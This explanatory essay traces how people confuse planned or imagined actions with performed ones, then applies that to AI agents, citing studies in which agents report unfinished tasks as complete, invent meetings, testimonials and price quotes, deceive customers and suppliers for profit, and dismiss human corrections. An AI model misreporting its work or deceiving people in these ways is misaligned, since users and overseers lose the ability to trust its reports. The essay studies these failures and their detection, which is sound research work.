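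In studies of laboratory actions, people answer "performed" or "imagined" instead of rating their belief, so their answers have no equivalent to a one-point rise on the childhood scale. Researchers use the same name for a small shift in belief about a distant event and a false memory of breaking a toothpick two weeks ago, but these are different outcomes. The false memory is closer to the situation of the employee who wonders whether they have already updated the website.

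### Who is susceptible

Researchers have had little success identifying who is especially prone to imagination inflation. Some studies found more of it in people who have vivid imagery or tend to dissociate (feel detached from their thoughts or surroundings), but others found no such link. In two studies, people with better working memory had fewer false memories of imagined events.

Doubting one's own memory does not seem to affect inflation either. In an earlier experiment, researchers told some students that they had recalled little of their childhood and asked whether they had ever had a concussion. These students showed no more inflation than the others. Dudek and Polczyk tested the idea again with 279 people, after publicly committing to their methods. They expected distrust to matter most among people who had received Sharman and colleagues' cues, since only someone who notices a difference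 between memory and imagination has to choose which to trust. They found no such effect, and people who generally distrusted their memory were no more susceptible to inflation than people who trusted it.

Nichols and Loftus asked whether people prone to one kind of false memory are also prone to others. They recruited 373 students for three tasks, though not all completed every one. In one task, students watched a video of an electrician stealing and then read an account with wrong details, such as a can of Pepsi instead of Coke. In another, they studied lists of related words, such as "note", "piano" and "sing", which tend to make people remember a word that wasn't listed, here "music". The third was a version of Goff and Roediger's experiment, with 54 actions and a week between sessions.

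Many of the correlations between errors on the different tasks were close to zero, and the rest were small. Nichols and Loftus conclude that there is probably no general trait of having false memories. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.12 between errors caused by wrong details and errors on word lists, so one accounts for only about 1.4% of the variation in the other. Unreliable measurement, which can hide a real connection, is unlikely to fully explain these low correlations, because people's errors on word lists are fairly stable. In one study, they correlated at 0.76 with the same people's errors two weeks later.

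Calvillo and colleagues found no correlation between imagination inflation for childhood events and imagination inflation for actions in the laboratory. So a shopkeeper could not use a memory test, even one about imagined events, to identify the employees whose "I've already done it" needs no checking.

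## Checking whether a planned action was carried out

The shop employee who keeps picturing the website update has to remember whether they have already done it, a problem called output monitoring. Plans make this hard because people think about an action before they do it. By Thursday afternoon the employee may remember the product page, the stock box and the number 40 from planning the update several times, and a memory of the real update would contain the same things. On Monday the plan was easy to recognise as a plan because it was about Thursday, but once Thursday has passed, the date no longer helps the employee tell the plan from a memory of the update.

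Koriat and Ben-Zur (1988), in *Remembering That I Did It*, describe how people omit an action because they wrongly believe they have done it, or repeat it because they wrongly believe they haven't. They cite evidence that when people confuse doing an action with imagining it, they tend to assume they did it. Koriat and Ben-Zur therefore expect omissions to be especially likely when someone has planned an action in detail.

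Whether omitting or repeating an action does more harm depends on the action. If the employee leaves out the update, the lamps sit unsold. Setting the stock figure to 40 twice does no harm, but adding 40 to it twice would let customers buy 40 lamps that the shop doesn't have.

### How people keep track

People can mark an action as done when they finish it, or judge later whether they did it. In Koriat and Ben-Zur's example, a secretary with a message for Mr Jones can tear up the note after delivering the message. On meeting Mr Jones again, the secretary can look for the note or try to remember the conversation. People may similarly mentally erase a finished plan or tag it as done, but Koriat and Ben-Zur found no conclusive evidence of this.

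They also interviewed 25 young people about everyday actions. When asked whether they had put on their shoes that morning, most relied on feeling the shoes on their feet. Locking the door leaves nothing to feel, so they had to recall something particular about that morning, such as dropping the keys. Details like this are good evidence that the action happened because they would not have been part of the plan.

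The interviewees estimated that about 13% of the time, they wrongly believed they had already told someone something. When they did pass on a message, story or joke, they discovered in about 10% of cases that they had told it before. When they went back to check on things like lights and locks, they found something they had not done about 9% of the time. The figure was 1% for the apartment door and about 17% for the lights. All these figures are rough because they are the interviewees' own estimates.

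### Forgetting that one has already acted

In *Telling the Same Story Twice*, Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988) measured repetition by having 20 people in their twenties and 20 people aged 65 to 87 study 28 words and recall them aloud, five times. The older group recalled fewer words on average (13 versus 22) but repeated about 22% of them, compared with 12% for the younger group.

Because people might repeat a word on purpose, for instance to help them think of others, the researchers ran a second experiment, with 60 people, to test memory for the act of recalling. Participants recalled a list once, did another task for 90 seconds, and then sorted all 24 words into those they had recalled and those they hadn't. Older people put 35% of the words they had recalled in the "not recalled" pile, compared with 8% for younger people. Older people who made more of these errors also tended to have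 repeated more words in an earlier task (a correlation of 0.40).

In a third experiment, eighty people studied some words and then sorted a pack of cards in which every word, studied or new, appeared twice. For each card, they judged whether they had studied the word and whether they had already sorted a card with that word. Younger people were better at judging what they had sorted than what they had studied (scores of 0.74 and 0.68, after subtracting false alarms), while older people were worse (0.44 and 0.51). A generally weaker memory therefore does not fully explain the older group's trouble remembering their own actions.

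In the second experiment, people rarely made the opposite error of claiming to have recalled a word they had missed. Older people did this for 7% of the words they had missed, and younger people for 5%. But participants had no plan to say any particular word at a particular time, so they had little to mistake for having said it. Tasks that people intend to do, and do repeatedly, are a harder test.

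### Doing the same thing every day

Someone who takes a pill every morning has many real memories of taking it, and needs to know whether one of them is from today. Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues (1998) studied this problem in *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging* by asking people to perform an action exactly once in each of 11 trials. Younger and older people both made few errors when they had one other task to do. When they also had to monitor a series of digits, older people repeated the action more often than younger people did. Older people were also more likely to omit the action and then report having done it.

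McDaniel, Bugg and colleagues (2009), in *Repetition Errors in Habitual Prospective Memory*, repeated the experiment with 31 younger and 57 older adults. Participants worked through 12 three-minute tasks while listening for pairs of odd digits. In each task they had to press the F1 key once, after at least 30 seconds, and at the end say whether they had pressed it. The researchers left out the first three tasks because some older participants had misunderstood the instructions.

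In the last five tasks, older adults pressed the key more than once about 16% of the time, and younger adults about 2%. Telling people to press again when unsure, rather than to leave it, made no reliable difference.

A third group, also older adults, had to put one hand on their head while pressing the key, and they repeated the action only about 6% of the time. McDaniel and colleagues suggest that the odd gesture made people pay attention to the press, or gave the memory sensory detail that a thought of pressing would lack. They warn that the gesture might stop working once it also became routine. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a more elaborate response tended to make older adults' errors worse.

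Participants rarely missed a key press that they believed they had made, and the groups did not differ reliably. However, the published averages imply that participants missed the press in about 63 of the 792 tasks analysed and reported having made it in about 36 of those. Asking them whether they had pressed the key would therefore have caught fewer than half of the missed presses.

Attention seems to matter more than age alone. In a second experiment, where the background task was easier and stayed the same throughout, older adults repeated the action no more often than younger ones. Their response times suggested that they were keeping track of each press.

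### Confirming a step nobody performed

Airline pilots carry out long sequences of familiar actions under time pressure and have checklists to catch what they miss. In August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after take-off. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed, and had not used the taxi checklist to check that they were extended. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) counts 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and did not catch the omission with the checklist.

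Lack of skill is a poor explanation for such lapses. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes (2003), in *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, read a random sample of 1,299 incident reports voluntarily filed by aviation staff. They found 75 memory failures by pilots, and in 74 the pilot had failed to carry out or keep track of an intention. In the other, a crew remembered another aircraft's clearance as their own.

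Thirteen of the reports described landings without permission. In all but one, the crew had forgotten to switch their radio to the control tower, which gives permission. The approach controller normally tells crews to switch at once, but in the cases Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller had told them to switch later, at a certain point on the approach. After that point, the view from the cockpit was the same as on flights where they already had permission. Nowinski and colleagues suggest that even a pilot who thought about it could confuse this flight with the many earlier ones. The memory would be real but from the wrong day, which makes it a source-monitoring error. Most of the crews noticed soon after landing, when they went to switch to the ground controller and found the radio still on the approach frequency.

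The same expectations can affect how a pilot answers the checklist. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes a pilot answering "set" without looking at the flap handle or gauge. According to the article, NASA's eye-tracking studies found that pilots sometimes don't look, or look and see what they expect to see. The pilot has probably set the flaps and answered "set" on every previous flight, so it is easy to give the same answer whether or not the flaps have moved.

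Berman observed 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure, however small. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports 899 deviations, 194 of which involved checklists. The two most common kinds made up nearly half of the checklist deviations. In one, pilots answered a checklist item without looking. In the other, crews set each control as they read out the item, when they should have set the controls from memory first and then used the list to check them, so no one checked the settings afterward.

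Pilots usually followed the procedures. One airline's checklists had 197 items per flight, and Dismukes and Berman estimated that crews deviated on probably well under 1% of opportunities. But crews caught or discussed only 18% of all deviations. They caught about half of the mistakes in setting up aircraft systems (32 of 62), but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrongly set system may have a visible effect, but an omitted check usually has none. On the flights whose consequences Dismukes and Berman assessed, 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome beyond slightly weaker safeguards. A pilot who answers "set" without looking will nearly always be right, so experience does little to correct the habit.

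Good checklist practice counters this by requiring a fresh observation. The crew sets the controls first, then goes through the list and looks at each item before answering. The Flight Safety Foundation article acknowledges that this is difficult, because checklists require slow, deliberate attention from people trained to work quickly and smoothly. Checklists are also prone to interruption. Reading out the gauge value is probably harder to do from habit than saying "set", though a pilot who hears the same value every day could recite that too.

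Aircraft also have a take-off warning that should sound if the flaps are in the wrong position. It does not depend on anyone's memory, but according to Dismukes and Berman, it failed in the August 1987 accident, in a similar US accident a year later and in Madrid in August 2008. In each case the flaps were not set for take-off.

### Comparing an agent's plan, log and report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared AI agents' plans and reports with the execution logs of what the agents did. The data came from SWE-chat, which Yang and colleagues also used. It contained 5,851 real coding sessions and 355,942 tool calls. The plan was the steps an agent said it would take, in prose or in a task list, and the report was its final message to the user.

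To make the records comparable, they turned each into a sequence of action types: reading, writing, executing commands, using the network, managing tasks or other agents, and anything else. They then looked for the longest series of types that two sequences share in the same order, allowing gaps. If LCS stands for the length of that series, the two main measures are:

Divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ number of steps in the plan

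Repair index = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] ÷ number of claims in the report

Divergence is 0 when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, and 1 when it contains none of them. The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log.

In an invented example, an agent says it will read a settings file, change a value, run the tests and download an updated package. It reads the file, changes the value and reads the file again. Then it reports that it changed the value and ran the tests.

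| Record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute, network |
| Log | read, write, read |
| Report | write, execute |

The plan and the log share "read, write", which is two of the four planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both claims in the report appear in the plan in the same order, for a score of 2/2, but only "write" appears in the log, for a score of 1/2. The repair index is the difference between these scores, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. It is positive here because the report falsely claims that the agent ran the tests, which it had planned to do but never did.

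In the 2,646 real sessions with both a plan and a log, average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of planned steps. Abandoning a step can be reasonable, since an agent may read the code and find the step unnecessary. Divergence did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code.

Among the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the report matched the plan better than the log (a positive repair index) in 38.7%, and the median index was zero. The index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.548. Reports typically matched the log better when agents had followed their plans exactly, and tended to match the plan better when agents had departed furthest from them.

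A user would have trouble noticing this from the report alone. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and on average reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model each report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, its lists scored an average F1 of only 0.20 against the logs.

### What the correlation can and cannot show

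Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the repair index cannot be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log raises the index's maximum possible value. For a report with four claims, the maximum is 0.25 with one missing step and 0.5 with two. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that the lengths of the three sequences do not explain the relationship, but that check does not remove this built-in link. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the correlation appears when the report is unrelated to the work.

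A positive index also doesn't mean that a report is false. Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and then run a command, but does them in the opposite order and reports the planned order. Divergence and the repair index are both 0.5, as in the worked case, but the agent did everything it reported. Few of the faulty claims that Yang and colleagues classified misstated whether an action happened, which is a reason to doubt that the drift towards plans means agents often invent actions.

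The index can also miss false claims because its action types are so broad. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass", but the only commands it had executed were searches through the test files. Searching and testing both count as "execute", so the log appears to contain the reported step unless someone reads the commands themselves.

The sequences also do not show why a report resembles a plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that they cannot tell from their data whether the cause is a tendency to tell coherent stories or a habit of building summaries around the plan, and that they have no evidence of intent.

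They also tried to measure directly how many claims the logs supported. Simple rules matched claims that named a file or command, and a language model judged the rest. To check the model, they hand-coded 99 of these remaining claims without seeing its verdicts. The model had judged 67% of them supported, compared with 36% by hand. It accepted 37 claims that the hand coding rejected, and made the opposite error seven times. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, was 0.185.

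They therefore draw no conclusions from the adjudicator's estimate that 35.3% of all claims lacked support. The hand-coded figure can't replace that estimate, because the sample contained only claims that the rules could not match. Divergence and repair do not use these verdicts, but they do depend on a model to extract plans from prose. In a hand-checked sample, 33 of the 171 planned steps were not in the text. The failed check also shows that giving an agent's report to a second model does not guarantee a strict review, because that model may also accept that a step happened when the log doesn't show it.

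### Waiting for the result

Tearing up the note records that the message was delivered only if the secretary does it after speaking to Mr Jones. If the secretary tears it up on the way to his office and is then interrupted, the missing note will later look like evidence that he got the message. A pilot who answers "set" before looking makes the same mistake, as does an agent that ticks off "run the tests" because it has reached that line of its plan. These cases suggest marking a step complete only after seeing its result, never because the plan lists it.

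In the shop, the agent should mark "restock the web shop" as done only when the web shop's software returns the new stock figure. The result also has to match the planned action. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but the log contained only file reads, edits and two commands that display the state of the project. Those two commands may well have succeeded, but neither pushes changes to a server. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking claims about outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed", to the action that verified the outcome.

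If there is no result, the item should stay open, but the agent should not simply repeat the action. The web shop may have accepted the update and its reply may have been lost, so adding 40 again would cause the double counting. The agent can first check how many lamps the web shop lists, much as a person who can't remember whether they sweetened their coffee can taste it.

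## Tracing a false event in a long-running agent's record

A false entry such as "40 units received" may do no harm until somebody relies on it. Suppose the shop's agent queries the carrier's tracking service about the lamps on Thursday morning and the request times out. The agent writes the entry anyway, and the session ends. That afternoon, in a new session, the agent reads the notes and sets the web shop's stock to 40. On Friday a customer buys six lamps, and an employee finds none in the stockroom. The employee can look for the source of the error in the execution log.

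| Step | In the shop | What to look for in the log |
|---|---|---|
| A result is missing or fails | The tracking request times out | A call that returned an error or nothing, or no call about the delivery at all |
| An expectation fills the gap | The lamps were due on Thursday, and it is Thursday | The last outside source for each detail in the claim |
| The agent writes a note in the past tense | "40 units received" | The command that wrote the note, and every tool result since the last "expected" |
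| A later session reads the note as fact | The afternoon session opens the file | A tool result that contains only the agent's own words, with no fresh check after it |
| The agent acts on the note | It sets the stock to 40 | The inputs to the action, and any later error that contradicts the note |

Working backwards is usually quickest. The employee can start from the stock update and search earlier mentions of the delivery until they reach the first one that lists the lamps as delivered. Later mentions may all be copies of it, so ten notes can be no stronger evidence than one. If no tool result before that first mention shows an arrival, the false event entered the record there.

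The expectation may not appear in the record, because a model can write the note without first writing down any reasoning. The note's details can still reveal it. The number 40 and the delivery date both appear in the supplier's reply from Monday, so the agent needed no new information to write the note.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first three steps follow one another directly. An agent looks up the addresses of hotels in Miami, but the lookup for one hotel times out and returns no address. The agent then tells the user that it has retrieved all the addresses, supplies a street address for that hotel and calls its beachfront location "confirmed". Anyone who reads the failed lookup next to the claim will see the problem, but in a long record the two may be days apart.

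Language models cannot yet reliably find the faulty step. *HINTBench* contains 596 agent logs, most of them synthetic, averaging 24 steps each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling logs with a dangerous failure from safe ones. When it also had to locate the faulty steps and name the type of failure, it scored 46 with five broad types and 36 with twelve narrower ones, even though an answer within three steps of the right place counted as correct. Some of this drop comes from having to name the type, but a model's warning that something went wrong still deserves more trust than its claim about which step was faulty.

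### An expected delivery treated as an arrival

The lamp example is invented, but agents have made almost the same mistake. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered goods by email. A second agent moved the goods from storage into the machine. The main agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

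A supplier would confirm an order and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, agents often assumed the goods had arrived, although the delivery might not come until later that day. The main agent then told a second agent to restock the machine, and the second agent reported an error because the items were not in storage. The main agent could have solved the problem by waiting for the email announcing the delivery, but it typically looked for some other explanation.

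In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

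In these runs, an outside result contradicted the false delivery almost immediately, and the agents explained it away. A reviewer should therefore examine the agent's response to the first error after a false entry as carefully as the entry itself.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked the storage once, before the goods had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods came, but Haiku kept threatening the supplier, eventually with a deadline of one second. It had treated a single observation of empty storage as a lasting fact. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar situation after hundreds of unproductive messages, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock.

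Backlund and Petersson also asked whether the agents failed because their context had filled up. Across nine models, the average day the context filled up was only weakly correlated with the average day sales stopped (0.167). On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. They conclude that growing input does not by itself explain the breakdowns. However, these averages cannot show whether a particular supplier's email was still in the context when the agent needed it.

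These models are now old. A second version of the test includes delayed and failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who demand refunds, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best-known problems of later models on these tests are deliberate falsehoods. The newspaper BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then withheld the money to protect its profits. Andon Labs, which runs the tests, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that this model deceived less but also earned less. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive tactics, such as telling a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

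An agent that invents a price quote to get a discount may still keep accurate notes. But if it records the quote without marking it as invented, a later session could take it for a real offer. These reports examine how honest models are when told to make money, so they provide little evidence about whether newer models still mistake a due date for a delivery.

### A meeting that existed only in the notes

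In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar task with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context window.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer. After employees objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

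Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with the security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop. Anthropic says it does not know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Nothing had made this meeting likely in the way an order makes a delivery likely. Claudius may have drawn some of the material from its emails, since it had tried to contact the security team and a reply would have been natural. To check the entry, a reviewer would look for an incoming message from security, because the agent's own emails show only that it wanted a conversation. A reviewer who looked only for harm might have missed the entry, since Claudius's behaviour improved after it. Another of its inventions was more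 obviously harmful, because for a time it told customers to send their payments to an account that did not exist.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders, and its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request. This made the delivery times it quoted longer and more realistic, and Anthropic counts it among the most effective changes. The model, tools and instructions all changed during this phase, so the shop's improvement cannot be credited to any one of them.

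Anthropic mentions no further invented meetings, but Claudius still accepted other people's claims too easily. During a vote to name a new agent that would act as chief executive, one employee said their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without evidence, and later announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive. It had seen only a message about a vote, not the vote itself. Its log would contain a real outside source for the claim, so a reviewer would also have to check whether the sender was in a position to know.

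### When other agents repeat the claim

A false event is harder to trace when several agents write to each other. In the AI Village, a long-running AI Digest project, agents with their own computers and memory files work on shared goals and talk in a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* follows one claim through the Village in 2025. The agents had built a web tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered, and both of its replies were rejections.

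Heifer declined politely, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that "this shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this counted as "social proof". In later emails the agents wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it and that the charity had adopted it. One email credited Heifer with a speed test that another agent, o3, had done.

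Claude Opus 4.1 had itself received and understood one of the rejections, but it eventually wrote in emails that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its memory file, which was included in every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim of social proof. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that by the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

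Here the agents did get an outside reply, but Sonnet inferred too much from it. Several agents then repeated the claim, which made it look better supported than it was. Every version came from one line of Sonnet's reasoning, and a reviewer could refute the claim by reading the two replies.

Humans can correct such claims only if the agents accept the correction. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day searching for a document they had made up. When humans told them it did not exist, the agents treated this as an attempt to mislead them and pointed to their records of the search. Those records showed only that they had searched, and a day of failing to find the document was, if anything, evidence that it did not exist. An agent later wrote in a history of the Village that the group had chosen to trust its collective experience over official statements.

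Some false entries start as placeholders. When o3 got stuck while creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password. Tekofsky suspected that o3 would lose track of which details it had invented as it condensed its memory, and found that it did this far more than other models in the Village. The original entry was harmless while o3 treated the account as fictional, and became an error when the agent lost that qualification.

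Agents can also disown things they did. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 saw messages from its own account in a conversation and suspected that someone had hacked it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (floomf2653) shows that Claude had sent the messages itself. A person who forgets having told a story makes the same kind of output-monitoring error.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues looked for failures more deliberately. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, memory files and extensive control of their own machines. Four of the agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

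A researcher asked Ash, an agent running on Kimi K2.5, to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic step, Ash wrote "Email account RESET completed". It had disabled its own email program and had not properly checked that the secret was gone. The "but not" test from the karate example applies here, since an agent can reset its email program but not delete the email.

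The study was designed to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often. Its agents had more freedom than the software's makers recommend, and they could edit all of their memory files, including the daily logs. A reviewer tracing a false event would therefore need a separate log that the agents could not change.

### Claiming to have read unopened files

In the field cases, it is often unclear how much of the evidence an agent could still see. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, removed much of this uncertainty with a test called OverclaimBench. They asked agents to review collections of files small enough to fit in each model's context window, then compared each agent's final report with the files it had opened.

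The five tasks were planning a software team's work from a backlog, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security problems, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The prompts asked agents to say how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to claim success. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' coding tools, and four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

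A file counted as opened if the agent or any of its subagents saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged how each of the 774 final reports dealt with the unopened files.

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
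| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues count the first two kinds of report as misleading, which gives the headline figure of 80.4%. Only the first kind contains a false statement about what the agent read. Across all 1,140 runs, 36% of reports contained such a statement and another 19% left out the gap.

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Misleading reports among the rest |
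|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% |

Similar totals can come from different behavior. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 10% of its incomplete runs but failed to mention the gap in 66%. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything.

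The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed more (77%), but a user who read their reports would know that the work was unfinished. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not, so whether they caught a defect depended mostly on what they had read.

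Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Overlooking one or two files near the end of a long job therefore does not fully explain the false claims.

In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, the researchers either required agents to use subagents or forbade it. Requiring subagents led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, misleading reports became more common for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Subagents could add a new source of error, because the main agent may know about their work only from what they report. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, as Smyth and colleagues note, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card is a developer's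 published account of how it tested a model.)

The percentages depend heavily on the tasks. The researchers chose large, interconnected collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. OverclaimBench therefore shows that current models readily make such claims in demanding reviews, but it does not show that four in five incomplete jobs of any kind end in a misleading report.

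### False reports in ordinary use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions. With the help of a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. This percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, so it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed or that a developer fixed without objecting.

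It also can't be compared directly with the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim, because they examined every report in their sample, whether or not a user had complained. Both studies used sessions from SWE-chat, so they are not fully independent either.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of complaints per developer message fell, but the share of complaints that involved misreporting rose. This doesn't show that misreporting itself became more common. Misreporting made up 27% of complaints about agents that run in a command-line window and 20% of complaints about those built into a code editor, and command-line sessions became more frequent over the period. Within each group, the rise was not statistically significant.

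Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected complaints from a wider range of users. In 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, they identified 6,623 descriptions of an agent mishandling a delegated task. In 679 of these (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. They also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no relation between how often Reddit users complained about a kind of failure and how many respondents had experienced it. The 10.3% therefore does not show how common such misreporting is. Respondents also considered the most serious kinds of failure the hardest to notice.

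Developers also check their own models for this problem. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

### Confusion or incentive

An agent might falsely write "I reviewed every file" because it has lost track of which files it opened, which would be a source confusion like those in human memory. It might also write this because its training favoured reports that sound successful. That would be closer to exaggeration, though the agent may not intend to deceive.

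Smyth and colleagues explain how incentives could lead an agent to claim falsely that it finished a task. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. If whoever rates a review sees only the final report, a confident claim of completeness may score better than an honest account of what is missing. The agent can earn the reward on an easy task by doing the work, but on a long and tedious task, doing the work takes far more effort than claiming to have done it. They also argue that false claims could arise even if the raters were never fooled. If agents nearly always finished their tasks during training, nothing would have taught them the difference between finishing a task and saying that they had.

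Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, yet they still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The remedy may have been too narrow, since a tedious but feasible review is different from an impossible task. The explanation may also have been incomplete. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training caused the false claims in their own experiment.

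Some of the emails from the AI Village also look more like persuasion than confusion. When agents promoted a puzzle game, they invented testimonials and user numbers, and the only reason they gave for the numbers in their reasoning was that such figures would "demonstrate relevance". No earlier event in the record resembled these claims, so the agents had nothing to confuse them with. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie and then did so. That is weak evidence that the agents did not lie deliberately, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

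The delivery errors in Vending-Bench are much harder to explain as exaggeration. The agents were not trying to impress anyone. They acted as though the goods had arrived, sending the second agent to fetch them, and the mistake cost them money. Opus 4.5 also acted on its false suspicion that a hacker was sending its messages, with nothing obvious to gain.

Confusion is most plausible when the evidence is no longer in the context window, as when an agent reopens its notes in a new session. Even an honest agent would then probably repeat "40 units received". Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all the episodes they studied to lost context, but this figure may be too low. They could not determine the cause of 48% of the misreporting cases, and developers' complaints are a poor source of evidence about what was missing from an agent's context.

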